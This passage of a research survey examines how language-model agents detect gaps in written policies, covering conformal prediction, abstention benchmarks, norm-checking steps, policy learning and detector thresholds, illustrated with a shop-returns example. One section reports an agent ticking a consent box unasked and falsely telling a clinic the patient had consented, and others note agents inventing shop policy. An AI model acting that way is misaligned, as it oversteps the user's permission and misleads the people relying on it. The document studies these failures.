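3. Choose an acceptable failure rate ε, sort the N values of κ from lowest to highest, and take the one at position (N + 1)(1 − ε), rounded up. Call it q.
4. In a new situation, keep every option with a probability of at least 1 − q.
5. If one option remains, carry it out. Otherwise, show the options to a person and ask.

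Suppose the shop has 19 reviewed returns and tolerates a failure rate of 10%. The position is 20 × 0.9 = 18, and the 18th lowest value is 0.70, so the agent keeps every verdict with a probability of at least 0.30. For the parcel on day 35, the model gives 0.58 to refusing and 0.36 to accepting. Both remain, so the agent asks. For the unopened lamp on day 12, only accepting remains, at 0.97, so the agent proceeds.

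Ren and colleagues tested KnowNo with Google's PaLM 2 in simulation and on real robots. In one experiment, a robot arm sorted toy food according to a person's partly known preferences. In another, a mobile robot in an office kitchen handled instructions such as the one about the bowl. They compared KnowNo with a simpler method that adds options in order of probability until the total passes a threshold. They tuned the threshold so that the simpler method matched KnowNo's success rate.

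| Experiment | Method | Right plans | How often the robot asked for help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting food (target 75%) | KnowNo | 76% | 58% of steps |
| Sorting food | Simpler method | 76% | 72% of steps |
| Sorting food | No help | 41% | Never |
| Kitchen (target 85%) | KnowNo | 87% | 67% of tasks |
| Kitchen | Simpler method | 87% | 81% of tasks |
| Kitchen | No help | 62% | Never |

KnowNo met its targets while asking for help less often, but it still asked in two out of three tasks, so the robot was not very independent. The researchers had deliberately made the tasks ambiguous. They also ran the kitchen tasks on GPT-3.5, without the physical robot. GPT-3.5 tended to choose options D and E over A and B, but the success rate stayed at 87% because calibration compensated for the poor probabilities by making the system ask for help 86% of the time.

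#### What the guarantee assumes

The guarantee rests on a simple argument about ranks. If the 19 reviewed returns and the new one come from the same source, the new return's κ is equally likely to fall in any of the 20 positions. The chance that it is among the lowest 18 is therefore 18 in 20, or 90%, whatever the quality of the model's probabilities. (Ren and colleagues used 400 calibration situations and a stricter version of the guarantee, so that one calibration set could serve many new situations.)

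The argument fails at its first step if the new return comes from a different source. Suppose the shop reviewed its returns in spring, when hardly anything arrived broken, and then switched to a careless courier. Broken deliveries now make up 5% of returns. The agent gives 0.95 to refusing them under norm 2, so its set contains only the refusal and the agent doesn't ask anyone. If the set contains the right verdict for 90% of the other returns, it does so for 0.95 × 0.90, or 85.5%, of all returns. That is not far below the promised 90%, even though the set never contains the right verdict for a broken delivery.

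The calibration set often doesn't represent cases that no norm-writer foresaw, so the guarantee may not hold when the agent needs it most. The agent can't use its own confidence to check whether the set represents a case, because the method provides no guarantee about confidence on new kinds of cases. A novelty score may flag some of them.

The guarantee also doesn't prevent misfires in familiar cases. Suppose the shop reviews 400 returns, 8 of them broken deliveries, and a manager correctly marks those 8 as "accept". The model gave "accept" a probability of only 0.03 for each of them, so their κ is 0.97. At a failure rate of 10%, the method ignores roughly the 40 highest values, which can include all 8. The agent can then refuse every broken delivery without asking and still meet the guarantee, which covers only the average over all returns. The shop could calibrate separately for goods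 that arrived broken, but only if it had already thought of them as a separate group.

Ren and colleagues name two more conditions, that the text given to the model describes the situation fully and that the person gives correct help. The shop might not meet either, since its form may omit damage in transit and a tired manager may confirm whatever the agent suggests. Option E is still useful because it lets the model assign probability to none of its verdicts being right. Without it, a shop agent has to divide its confidence between accepting and refusing even when the norms don't settle the case.

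### Whether models recognize that a text has no answer

All these methods depend on the model reacting in some way when a text doesn't settle a question. *Interpretation of Natural Language Rules in Conversational Machine Reading* (Saeidi, Bartolo et al., 2018) introduced ShARC, an early test that used actual rules. It contains 948 pieces of rule text, on subjects such as benefits and traffic law, and 32,436 points in conversations about them. At each point, a program must answer "yes", "no" or "irrelevant", or ask a follow-up question. For example, someone who works for an employer in Canada asks whether to keep paying UK National Insurance. The rule covers only the first 52 weeks abroad, so the program should ask how long the person has been away.

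The labels roughly match two of the doubts above. A follow-up question asks for a missing fact, and "irrelevant" means that the rule doesn't apply. On conversations without background information, Saeidi and colleagues' best program chose correctly among the four responses 81% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

But the test of relevance was easy. Saeidi and colleagues created the irrelevant cases by pairing a rule with a random question from a different document, such as a rule about maternity leave with a question about fishing licences. In *Neural Conversational QA*, Verma, Sharma and colleagues (2019) found that two thirds of the training cases with no background information and no earlier conversation had the answer "irrelevant". They wrote a crude program that gave this answer if both were missing and the question shared few words with the rule. Otherwise it put "Are you"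 before the next clause of the rule to make a question, or repeated the customer's last yes or no. It was right 63.7% of the time on the full task, compared with 66.0% to 68.6% for three neural networks. Such a program would not mark norm 1 as irrelevant to the daughter's request about the radio her dead father ordered, because the request shares many words with the norm.

#### Sufficient context

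Later work dealt with facts rather than rules. Many language-model systems search a collection of documents and add the passages they find to the model's prompt, which is also how many agents receive a long policy. In *Sufficient Context*, Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024) asked whether those passages contain enough information to answer the question. They define a context as sufficient for a question if a plausible answer exists given the information in it. One can judge this without knowing the right answer. "Ali lives in Paris" is not sufficient for the question of which country he lives in, since there is a Paris in Texas, but it becomes sufficient if the text adds that he took a train from Paris to Marseille.

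Applied to norms, the definition would flag silence, as with the radio, and ambiguity, as with the neighbour's parcel. It would not flag the kettle misfire, because norm 2 gives a plausible answer.

Models can make this judgement quite well when asked directly. With one example in its prompt, Gemini 1.5 Pro agreed with human labels on 93% of 115 difficult cases. Models are much worse at acting on the judgement while they answer. Adding retrieved passages made them abstain less often, even though many of the passages were insufficient. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's abstentions fell from 84% of questions to 52%, and Gemini 1.5 Pro's from 100% to 19%, while GPT-4o's changed little. Joren and colleagues suggest that any related text makes a model more confident. A shop's policy is always related to a customer's request, so the presence of norm 1 could make an agent more likely to answer a question that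 norm 1 doesn't settle.

They also trained a simple statistical model to predict wrong answers from two signals, the sufficiency label and the model's own confidence, which resemble the two terms of the formula for the kettle. Among the answers given, the share that were right rose by 2 to 10% compared with using confidence alone, depending on the model and the questions. There was no gain for a small model that got only 18% of one question set right.

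Joren and colleagues found that models answered 35% to 62% of questions correctly despite insufficient context, mostly because they knew the answer from their training. The researchers reasonably count this as success, so they don't make a system abstain whenever the context is insufficient. But an agent that lets the daughter return the radio because most shops do is filling a gap in this shop's policy with a norm from elsewhere, and nobody in the shop will know unless the agent mentions it. An agent working from norms therefore has more reason to say when its text is insufficient than a system that answers trivia questions.

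#### Benchmarks of abstention

AbstentionBench tests the same ability more broadly. Kirichenko and colleagues combined 20 datasets containing over 35,000 unanswerable questions in total and tested 20 models on them. The questions are unanswerable for six kinds of reasons: the answer is unknown, the premise is false, the question concerns events after the model's training, the answer is a matter of opinion, background details are missing, or the asker's intention is unclear. For example, "My dog was prescribed 5mg/kg Prednisone, how much should I give her?" omits the dog's weight. A model got credit for any response that withheld a definite answer, including a request for clarification. Another language model marked the responses and agreed with human markers 88% of the time.

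Recall, the share of unanswerable questions on which a model abstained, ranged from almost perfect on a set of famous unknowns to almost zero on a set of medical cases with details missing. Larger models were hardly better. Two models with extra training in step-by-step reasoning abstained 24% less on average than the models they were built from, even on mathematics problems from which the researchers had removed necessary information. The models often invented the missing details. Some expressed doubt while reasoning and then gave a definite answer. Instructions that described when to abstain improved recall without causing many needless abstentions.

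These models date from 2024 and early 2025, so their scores are a poor guide to systems in use in late 2026. The contrast between doubt in the reasoning and certainty in the answer is more useful to a shop, because it suggests reading the reasoning as well as the verdict. The drawback is that the marker counted more needless abstentions when it also saw the reasoning, particularly for a model trained to keep interrupting its reasoning with "Wait".

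Results from 2026 suggest that abstention is still unreliable, at least in the models tested. *Omni-Modal Dissonance Benchmark* (2026) gave models evidence in several forms, such as video and sound, and made some of it contradictory. When all of it conflicted, people declined to answer in about 98% of cases, but no model did so in more than 82%. The models also abstained too often when one reliable source remained. Asking them to reason step by step made eight of ten match people more closely. Kirichenko and colleagues studied the effect of training rather than of a request in the prompt, so their findings don't conflict with this result.

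*Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (2026) tested small models that answer from supplied passages, with prompts that told them to abstain if the passages were insufficient or to check first whether they were sufficient. As the title indicates, such prompts fail when the text is misleading. The broken kettle poses a similar difficulty, since norm 2 looks like the text that should settle the case. But the misleading passages in such tests contain factual errors, whereas norm 2 is a real norm of the shop, and the mistake is using it here.

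The factual benchmarks therefore apply best to silence and missing facts, where the norms leave the answer noticeably incomplete. They apply less well to ambiguity, because a vague policy usually allows several good answers. They offer little for misfire beyond the questions with false premises. Even in those, the false premise is in the question, where the model can examine it, whereas in the kettle case it is an unstated assumption of norm 2.

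A test built for policies can still have this blind spot. *AdaGuard* (2026) concerns models that judge whether a message complies with a written policy, and its scoring sheet grades understanding of the policy separately. Within that component, 40% of the mark is for stating the policy's scope accurately, 30% for recognizing the exceptions stated in the policy, and 30% for engaging with the policy's wording. If the policy states no exceptions, the model automatically gets full marks for recognizing them. An agent that refused the broken kettle would therefore get a perfect score for recognizing exceptions, because norm 2 doesn't list any.

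## How language-model agents check their norms before acting

Novelty scores and confidence estimates put a number on a case or an answer. An agent that works from a written policy can also do something more direct, which is to go through the policy before it acts and stop if the policy runs out. Such a check has five steps:

1. Describe the case, including who is asking, what they want and what the agent knows about the facts.
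2. Search the norm base for norms that might apply.
3. Test the conditions of each candidate norm against the facts.
4. Ask whether the norms whose conditions hold settle what the agent has to decide.
5. Return a verdict with the norm behind it, or return "not covered" with the reason.

Suppose the shop agent runs this check when the daughter asks to return the radio her dead father ordered. It notes in its description that she isn't the buyer. The search returns all three of the shop's norms, and only the conditions of norm 1 hold. At step 4, the agent finds that norm 1 leaves her question open, so it returns "not covered" and gives the reason that no norm deals with who may return goods. Without step 4, it would have accepted the return under norm 1 and issued a refund.

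Each step can go wrong, and the next step usually can't detect the mistake.

### Describing the case

An agent with a large norm base tends to search it using a summary of the request, and it finds norms most easily when the summary uses the policy's terms. For example, "Unopened radio, day 21" matches norm 1 perfectly but leaves out the daughter, and "Not in original condition" leaves out the courier who broke the kettle. A safer summary would also list the details that the policy has no terms for, so that the agent can consider them in step 4.

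In *DoubleAgents*, Long, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested how much the description of a situation affects which policies an agent picks. Their agent organizes a university seminar series by email. Before each move, it picks the relevant policies from a list, such as following up after two working days of silence. They compared its picks with the policies that users had approved in 30 situations from a user study, using F1, a score that reaches 1 when the agent picks all the right policies and no wrong ones. The agent scored 0.70 when given a summary of progress so far, and between 0.11 and 0.27 when given raw details of the speakers, the time slots or both. The description may not explain this gap, because only the summary prompt, of the four printed in the paper, includes the list of policies. With the other three, the model may not have seen the list at all.

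A description can also go out of date. An airline passenger may ask about baggage and then decide to cancel, so a search at the start would not have covered cancellation rules. In *PolicyBank*, Choi, Yoon and colleagues (2026) made the policy search a tool that the agent can call whenever the conversation turns to something new. The agent sees a list of headings, picks the relevant ones and receives the full entries. Agents using this tool did only slightly worse than agents given every entry from the start.

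### Searching the norm base

An agent that finds no applicable norm can't tell from that alone whether none exists or its search missed one. How strongly the result suggests that none exists depends on how good the search is and how often the norms don't cover a situation.

Suppose that 5% of cases have no norm, and that when a norm exists the search finds it 90% of the time. Out of 1,000 cases, 50 have no norm, and the search returns nothing for all of them. It also returns nothing for 95 of the other 950 because it misses their norms. Only 50 of the 145 empty results, or about 34%, are therefore cases with no norm. If the search finds existing norms 99% of the time, it misses only 9.5 on average, and 50 out of 59.5 empty results, or about 84%, are cases with no norm.

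The harm from the 95 misses depends on what the agent does next. If it asks a staff member, that person spends a minute pointing to the norm. If it applies a default such as "whatever is not forbidden is permitted", it may permit something that a written norm forbids.

Searching again helps if the second search differs from the first. A second search that independently finds 90% of the missed norms would raise the 34% to 84%. But two searches with similar wording tend to miss the same norms. If the second search finds only half of what the first missed, the figure would rise only to 51%.

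The example also assumes that a search always returns nothing when no norm exists. Many search programs rank texts by similarity and return the closest ones, even when none is relevant. If the program returns a plausible but irrelevant norm in 20 of the 50 silent cases, and the agent accepts it, only 24% of empty results are silent cases. The agent also never flags the 20 cases where it accepted an irrelevant norm.

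#### Finding the right rules among many

The shop can avoid the search by putting its three norms in the prompt, but an agent can still overlook a norm it has been given. Yuan, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *RuleTrek*, using 240 cases in six fields, including tax, cybersecurity and game rules. Each case is a folder containing the rule documents and the facts, which are spread over several files. In one task, the agent lists the rules needed to solve the case and the relations between them, without solving it. The best of 11 models, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, averaged 62.47%.

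That figure is the mean of two ratings from 0 to 100 that another language model gave each answer, one for whether it had the right rules and one for whether it had the right relations between them. An agent that found every rule but got half of the relations wrong might score about 75. The judge had instructions not to compute a hit rate. The figure therefore isn't the share of rules found and can't replace the 90% in the example above, but it does show that leading models often get the set of rules or its structure wrong.

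The models' mistakes are more useful for the shop than the average. In cybersecurity cases, models often found the general requirement but overlooked the control that applies under specific conditions. In a game, they merged the separate rules for fast, normal and slow travel. The shop's agent could similarly find norm 1 for the unopened cheese but miss norm 3. Because it has found a norm, nothing prompts it to look further.

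In a tax case, Qwen3.8-Flash missed a rule that short-term and long-term capital gains must be combined before any later calculation. It then checked its output several times but still submitted a tax of $16,564 instead of $15,644. When the researchers supplied the rules, the same model got the right answer in six steps instead of 15.

Yuan and colleagues also sorted GPT-6.1 Sol's failures on whole cases by the earliest decisive error. In 54.9% of them, the model had the relevant material but chose the wrong set of rules, so a better search wouldn't have helped. Yet supplying the right rules raised its score on whole cases only from 55.29% to 60.43%. Many cases may contain more than one trap, so that a model with the right rules still fails when it applies them. The average score of all models fell from 76.5 on cases with at most three rules to 23.6 on cases with at least 14.

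RuleTrek doesn't test whether a model can recognize that its rules don't cover a case. Two annotators checked that each case had exactly one answer under the rules, and the researchers revised any case that didn't. "Not covered" is therefore never the right response, and an agent that always gave a verdict would not be penalized for it.

#### When an empty result can count as silence

The shop can make an empty result more informative by declaring which of its lists are complete. *Hybrid AI Patterns* (Handschuh, Wiegand and Raichle, 2026), a catalogue of thirteen ways to combine language models with rules, uses a rule engine that treats a missing fact as unknown unless the programmer has declared that kind of fact closed. If the shop keeps a full list of perishable goods and declares it closed, a box of soap that isn't on the list counts as not perishable. If the list hasn't been declared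 closed, the engine returns "unknown" for the soap.

The same could apply to norms. If the shop declares that its three norms are all it has on returns, an agent that reads all three and finds nothing about heirs can report that the shop has no norm about them. If the agent instead searches a 400-page staff manual, it can only report that it found nothing and which terms it tried.

Handschuh and colleagues also insist on separating four results: the call to the model fails, the reply is in the wrong format, the model judges the matter unclear, or the rules leave the answer unknown. Only the last two concern the norms, so a team that labels all four "not covered" could end up rewriting its policy because of network faults.

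### Reading a norm and not applying it

At step 3, the agent has the right norm and has to check whether its conditions hold. *BABA-Bench* (Vasudevan, Mehta and Sweeney, 2026) found that agents often fail at this step. It has 47 simulations built from real cases in which an advocate helped a patient get care, for example by finding out which insurer pays for a walker and ordering it. The agent has to contact clinics, insurers and suppliers. As it takes each action, a program checks whether it has the patient's permission and evidence for the facts it uses.

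Fourteen models each attempted every simulation three times. They reached every required outcome in 921 of the 1,974 runs, but broke at least one rule in 254 of those 921 (28%). The most common violation was a missing permission. Across all runs, 82% of permission incidents concerned the patient's consent.

The agents could open any of 15 guides to good practice, one of which explains when to get consent, and they read that guide in 76% of runs. Averaged over nine models, 29% of the runs in which a model had read the guide still contained a permission incident, compared with 39% of the runs in which the same model had not. Reading the guide may have helped a little, but the agents chose whether to read it, so the runs may have differed in other ways too.

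In one run, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 was helping a patient who wanted a mobility scooter. The agent asked whether it could contact his primary care office and sign a consent form for that office, and he agreed. The form had a box to confirm that the patient had reviewed when the authority ends and how to revoke it. The agent ticked the box without asking him. Later it booked an evaluation at a wheelchair clinic, gave the clinic his date of birth and insurance number, and told the clinic that he had signed a consent for this, although he had consented only to contact with the primary care office.

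The agent knew the norm, since it had asked for permission once. But it seems to have treated consent as a finished task, even though the norm applies again whenever a new party receives the patient's data. A check at the start of a job would miss this, so the agent has to check before each action that could trigger a norm.

Sampling the same model several times is a poor way to catch such errors. In 68% of the cases where a model missed a permission in a simulation, it missed it in at least two of its three runs. In the scooter case, all 16 runs that reached every outcome put a false authorization on the same form, although a safe route existed.

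Vasudevan and colleagues also gave two models a verified plan for each case. The share of runs that reached every outcome without breaking a rule rose from 29.8% to 91.5% for Gemini 3.7 Flash and from 44.0% to 97.2% for Muse Spark 1.2. The models could follow a safe plan that spelled out the permissions. This suggests that a shop should, where it can, turn a norm into a step in the procedure, such as a required question about damage in transit, instead of relying on the agent to remember it. However, a plan, like a list of countersigns, covers only what somebody foresaw.

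Applying a norm can also change the facts for the next one. In one RuleTrek case, a spell protects a character the first time an injury would be fatal and then ends. Qwen3.8-Flash found this rule but kept treating the spell as active, so it was wrong about everything that happened to the character afterwards.

### Noticing that the norms do not settle the case

At step 4, an agent can fill a gap in its norms from general knowledge and present the result as policy. When asked about the radio, a shop agent might reply, "Our policy allows close relatives to return goods with a copy of the death certificate." Many shops probably have such a norm, but this one hasn't adopted it, and the daughter will reasonably rely on the answer.

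As with a panel of interpreters, one safeguard is to require a quotation from the source. In Handschuh and colleagues' designs, the program that calls the model checks whether the quotation occurs word for word in the source, and a rule rejects any statement whose quotation doesn't. This check would reject the invented norm about death certificates, but it also rejects correct statements from a model that quotes badly. A small open model extracted 45% of the information correctly under a strict quotation rule and 60% without it.

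If an agent refuses the lamp on day 40 and quotes norm 1 exactly, a program that only matches words would still pass the refusal. Someone or something else has to judge whether the quoted words settle the case.

#### A detector that asks the organizer

Long and colleagues gave their seminar agent a separate component that checks whether its policies cover a situation. When a speaker replies, GPT-4o processes the message together with the current policies and outputs either "Clear" or "FLAG" followed by a question for the organizer. In the paper's walkthrough, a professor asks whether she can present by video. No policy covers remote talks, so the detector stops the agent and sends the organizer a question about whether to allow it or insist on a visit.

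The researchers tested the detector on 100 messages, half of which it should have flagged.

| What the detector received | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| A short instruction | 79% |
| Fuller instructions and examples | 88% |
| Fuller instructions, examples and the policies | 93% |

In the middle row, the detector had no access to the policies, yet it was right 88% of the time. It must have been detecting requests that would be unusual for any seminar, such as a speaker on maternity leave proposing a colleague. Adding the policies raised accuracy by only five points. The component is therefore closer to a novelty detector than its purpose suggests, and it would probably do worse on an ordinary-looking request that the organizer's policies happened not to cover.

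The instructions also call for flagging medical information and last-minute changes, which may need a person's attention whether or not the policies cover them. The test messages cover only 20 situations, each of which another model wrote up in five styles. The accuracy figure doesn't separate misses from false alarms.

Ten people then used the whole system with simulated speakers on two days. One called the flags one of its most important features because "it flags when it doesn't know". Another had skimmed a reply and thought everything was settled until a flag showed otherwise. Participants grew more comfortable letting the agent send most kinds of email, but their comfort did not increase significantly for emails that ask a speaker to clarify something. One participant explained that such emails usually fall outside the plan and the policies.

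### Turning an answer into a norm

Long and colleagues' system saves each answer the organizer gives, because an organizer who is asked the same question every week will soon stop reading the questions. When the organizer in the walkthrough types "Zoom is allowed", the agent replies to the professor and adds a policy that allows video talks on request. If another speaker asks to present by video, the policies now cover the request, so the detector should not flag it.

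This closes the gap but turns one decision into a general norm. In another of the paper's examples, the organizer prefers a visit because the audience may be large. In the paper, this kind of preference produces a policy that remote participation is not preferred. If the policy leaves out the reason, it will misfire later, when the agent discourages a speaker from presenting remotely to an audience of eight. Ripple-down rules avoid part of this problem because they store the case that prompted each exception. An agent could likewise store the organizer's reason and the original request with every new policy, and ask again when the reason doesn't fit.

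Choi and colleagues' system, PolicyBank, learns from developers who test an agent before release. They define a policy gap by comparing two functions. The specified policy, π_spec, is what the written text permits or denies, and the required policy, π_req, is what the organization actually wants. For a situation σ and an action a, the gap is the set of pairs on which the two disagree:

Gap = {(σ, a) : π_spec(σ, a) ≠ π_req(σ, a)}

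A gap in this sense differs from silence in the norms, because both functions must return "permit" or "deny" for every pair and so cannot mark a case as one that the text leaves open. The broken kettle is a gap on this definition, but there is no gap if the agent refuses the lamp on day 40 and the shop would have refused it too, even though no norm forbids the return.

Choi and colleagues looked for gaps in the same airline and retail settings that Cao audited. They examined tasks that four leading models kept failing, and found three patterns:

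- The text gives examples that the agent takes as a complete list. The airline's insurance covers cancellations for "health or weather reasons", but the answer key accepts other unforeseen reasons too.
- The text leaves out an exception. A retail customer may exchange an item only for a different version of the product, but the answer key allows an identical replacement for a broken chair.
- The text links two things that should be independent. Compensation for a delay seems to require that the passenger also change or cancel the flight.

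Cao found the last clause ambiguous, while Choi and colleagues treat the answer key as the airline's true requirement. Some of these disagreements began as suspected mistakes in the key. The experiment can therefore test whether an agent learns what an authority wants, but not whether the authority is right.

Thirty new tasks repeat the gaps in simpler, different or more complicated forms, and each comes shortly after the task that exposed the gap. After every task, PolicyBank reviews the task and the developer's comments, then adds or revises an entry stating when a tool may be used, or leaves its entries unchanged. The table shows how often the agents passed the new tasks.

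| Agent's model and setting | Policy text only | With PolicyBank |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro, airline | 1% | 74% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, airline | 30% | 72% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, retail | 31% | 83% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, retail | 47% | 78% |

When Gemini received a clarification written by the researchers, it passed 90% of the airline tasks. PolicyBank closed 73 of the 89 points between 1% and 90%, the 82% reported in the paper's summary. Its results were less consistent than this suggests, since Gemini passed 48% of the tasks four times in a row with PolicyBank and 87% with the clarifications.

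The developers, not the agent, noticed the gaps. When they reported only whether a task had passed or failed, Gemini's pass rate on the airline tasks was 31%, and it did not pass any single task four times in a row. The gains came when they also explained what should have happened, for example that the agent should have offered compensation. Before any feedback, Gemini passed 66% of the original airline tasks and 1% of the new ones, so it was competent but followed the text without detecting a problem in it.

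Even with explanations, the system sometimes learned the wrong rule at first. After the developers told it that insurance covered more than health and weather, it widened the entry so much that it let a passenger cancel because they had changed their mind. Further feedback led it to separate unforeseen reasons from voluntary ones. In a live system, the airline would have borne the cost of any cancellations wrongly allowed before that correction.

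### Letting rules decide or letting the model decide

A shop can put its norms in the prompt and have the model decide, or put them in a rule engine and use the model only to read the customer's message. The engine applies the norms consistently but can't take account of anything outside their vocabulary. A model that decides for itself may notice what is odd about the broken kettle, but it may also invent a norm or forget one.

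Handschuh and colleagues compared the two arrangements in several experiments. In one, a system had to go through an intake protocol, asking questions and applying a rule to each answer. The combination of rules and model was right in all 770 runs, with protocols of up to 96 questions. A model that applied the rules itself did nearly as well up to 48 questions, but was right in only 39 of 60 runs at 64 questions and 31 of 60 at 96. Most of its errors at those lengths were unsafe.

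Adding a rule engine didn't always improve accuracy. On a simple review of five documents, the model alone was right every time, at less than half the cost. In a simulated telephone service that decides how urgently callers need care, the model alone was initially right in 274 of 280 calls and the combination in 243. The combination's errors had a single cause, and once the researchers found it in the records and fixed it, the combination was right in 278. The researchers measured their own engine, mostly on artificial protocols, so the exact turning point may differ elsewhere. But a shop with three norms is well below it, and accuracy alone gives it little reason to buy a rule engine.

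Those experiments tested whether a system applies known rules correctly. Two designs in the catalogue address gaps in the rules more directly, but neither has been measured separately yet. In the first, the model proposes an action, and a rule admits it only if the task allows it. For example, an admissions agent that may look up requirements and write to an applicant can't also send her an offer. This limits the damage a gap can do, but the agent gets the same refusal, "action not granted for this task", whether somebody decided against the action or nobody thought of it.

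In the second design, the rules decide every case they can, and the rest go to a model and then to a person. In an example with three applicants, the rules admit one and reject another, but don't decide on the third, who has a degree from Bologna and a result from a different English test. The model writes an assessment of the third applicant, and an admissions officer decides. Handschuh and colleagues warn against using the model's own confidence to choose which cases go to a person. That would let the broken kettle through, but so would their gate, because the rules do reach a decision on it.

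A third design in the catalogue could be adapted to fill this gap. Several sources each give a verdict, and the strictest one applies, according to a ranking set in advance. The shop could rank "ask a person" above both "refuse" and "accept". The engine would refuse the kettle return under norm 2, and a model that had read the customer's message could change that verdict to "ask a person", but it could never accept the return by itself. However, the false alarms of every source add up, and Handschuh and colleagues' only figures for this design come from hackathon projects whose results they did not rerun.

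## Testing a detector and choosing when it should flag

Whatever a detector computes, someone has to decide how much doubt should make the agent call a person. If the threshold is too low, staff spend their time confirming obvious cases. If it is too high, the agent handles uncovered cases without asking, such as by refusing the broken kettle. The right threshold depends on how much harm each kind of error does and how often uncovered cases occur.

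### The threshold

Let p be the probability that the norms do not cover a case, F the cost of a false alarm and M the cost of a miss. If the agent flags the case, it wastes F when the norms turn out to cover it, so the expected cost is (1 − p)F. If the agent doesn't flag the case, the expected cost is pM. Flagging is cheaper when (1 − p)F < pM, which rearranges to

p > F / (F + M)

Suppose a false alarm costs the shop 1 unit of staff time and a miss costs 50, counting the refund it eventually pays and the customers it loses. The agent should then flag a case when the probability that its norms don't cover it is above 1/51, or about 2%. An agent that is 95% sure its norms cover a case should still ask somebody. If both errors cost the same, the threshold is 50%.

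The cost of a miss varies from case to case, so a single threshold for all returns is a compromise. The threshold is about 17% for a pen, where a miss might cost 5, and 0.2% for a piano, where it might cost 500.

The formula also assumes that whoever receives the flag notices the problem. If staff notice only a share q of the problems flagged to them, the threshold becomes F / (F + qM). When q is one half, the threshold rises to 3.8%, because a flag takes up staff time but prevents nothing if they miss the problem.

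The shop needs a calibrated p to use the formula, and p has to measure doubt about whether the norms cover the case, not about whether a refusal follows from norm 2. AUROC doesn't help set the threshold, since it depends only on how a score ranks cases.

### What rarity does to the flags

Suppose the shop handles 10,000 returns and its norms don't cover 1% of them, or 100. The table compares two detectors that each catch 90 of those and differ only in how often they flag a covered return.

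| | Flags 10% of covered cases | Flags 1% of covered cases |
|---|---|---|
| Hits | 90 | 90 |
| False alarms | 990 | 99 |
| All flags | 1,080 | 189 |
| Share of flags that are right | 8.3% | 47.6% |
| Cost of errors (1 per false alarm, 50 per miss) | 1,490 | 599 |

With a 10% false alarm rate, eleven out of twelve flags are wrong, although the detector judges nine cases in ten correctly. There are 99 covered cases for every uncovered one, so even a small error rate among them produces more wrong flags than right ones. Catching all 100 uncovered cases would raise the share of right flags only to 9.2%, so the shop can improve that share far more by reducing false alarms.

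The poor-looking detector is still worth having at these costs. Without any detector, the 100 misses would cost 5,000, and flagging everything would cost 9,900. The calculation leaves out how false alarms affect the person who reads the flags. If they make staff so careless that they overlook half of the 90 real problems, the cost rises from 1,490 to 3,740. Compton and colleagues used a simulated expert that never tired, so their study could not show this effect.

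Test sets usually have a larger share of uncovered cases than the shop does. In *Policy-as-Skill* (2026), which tests a system that supports policy decisions, 453 of the 600 cases need human review, so a program that flagged every case would be right 75.5% of the time. In the shop, it would be right 1% of the time. Long and colleagues' seminar detector was 93% accurate on a set of messages, half of which deserved a flag. If it erred equally often on both halves and performed just as well in the shop, about 12% of its flags there would be right. A detector's hit rate and false alarm rate may carry over from a test to the shop, but the share of its flags that are right doesn't, because that share depends on how common uncovered cases are.

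The definition of "false alarm rate" also needs checking. *Integrated Novelty Detection Systems* (2026) defines it as the fraction of alarms that are false. By that definition, the detector in the middle column has a false alarm rate of 92%, not 10%.

*Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (2026) tested a detector on programming tasks in which software tests check an AI's code against a written specification. Some tests demand a detail that the specification leaves open, much as an answer key can demand one reading of a vague policy. Two language models looked for these faulty tasks, and the detector flagged a task only if both judged it faulty. The researchers tuned the prompt on one part of the data, froze it, and scored the other part once. The pair flagged 89% of the faulty tasks and 4% of the sound ones. One of the two, a GPT model, flagged 94% of the faulty tasks and 18% of the sound ones on its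 own.

Across the shop's 10,000 returns, the GPT model alone would produce five more hits than the pair but 1,386 more false alarms, so using it alone would be better only if a miss were more than 277 times as bad as a false alarm. However, the pair's 4% false-alarm rate comes from only four false alarms in roughly a hundred tasks. The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1.6% to 10%, so the share of the shop's flags that are right could be anywhere from 36% down to 8%.

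### Deciding that a case is uncovered

Measuring any of these rates requires knowing which cases the norms fail to cover. When the norms are silent, a careful reader can usually tell from the text. When a norm misfires, somebody has to decide whether the shop would stand by the verdict, and two managers may disagree. Partial coverage is also hard to label. *AI-Assisted Cybersecurity Policy Assessment* (2026) describes a policy that requires reviews of privileged accounts without naming who does them or how often. That policy covers whether reviews are needed but not whether one is overdue, so the label depends on what the agent has to decide.

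Published test sets contain many doubtful labels. *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark* (Xiao and Cai, 2026) audited nine public tests of policy-based decisions. One of them, PolicyGuardBench, gives a model a policy and a summary of what an agent did, and asks whether the agent broke the policy. The audit found 279 groups of records with identical inputs and conflicting labels. In the test portion of the benchmark's stricter version, any program that always gives the same answer to the same input must disagree with at least 61 of the 11,545 labels. Xiao and Cai don't conclude that 61 labels are wrong, because the summaries may have left out a fact that distinguished the cases.

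Doubtful labels distort comparisons as well as scores. When Cao left out the seven airline tasks with ambiguous clauses, GPT-5's lead over Kimi grew from 12.5 to 16.2 points. Cao recommends that a test accept several outcomes where the policy supports several. A test of a detector should also label such cases "not covered", since those are the cases the detector is supposed to find.

An apparent false alarm may be a mistake in the labels. The two judges in *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* flagged four tasks that were labeled as sound, and for each one both judges pointed to a specific choice that the tests required but the specification left open. Their hit rate also depended on the source of the labels. They caught 65 of 67 faulty tasks from one source and 35 of 45 from another.

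### Labels from a panel

The most direct test is to have people label real cases. The shop could draw past returns at random and give them to three members of staff, at least one of whom has the authority to change the norms. Each would say what verdict the norms give and, separately, whether they would stand by it. A case counts as covered if all three give the same verdict and stand by it. It counts as uncovered if they agree that the norms give no verdict, or one that they would overturn. The shop should report the detector's results on the remaining, split cases separately.

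Dropping the split cases makes the test easier where a detector is most likely to fail, because it removes many of the ambiguous cases along with the labels that look less reliable.

*When Should Enterprise Policy Decisions Be Learned* (2026) illustrates the tradeoff between realistic cases and certain labels. The researchers first had two commercial models label cases based on real statutes and internal policies, but could not defend the resulting labels. They then wrote artificial policies as programs, so that running the program gave the right action, and had models turn the programs into prose. Another model looked for an alternative reading of each case, and the researchers discarded the case if it found a valid one. This made the labels defensible, but the researchers concede that a model could do well on such policies and badly on a real company's documents. Their filter would also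 be wrong for testing a detector, because it removes the ambiguous cases.

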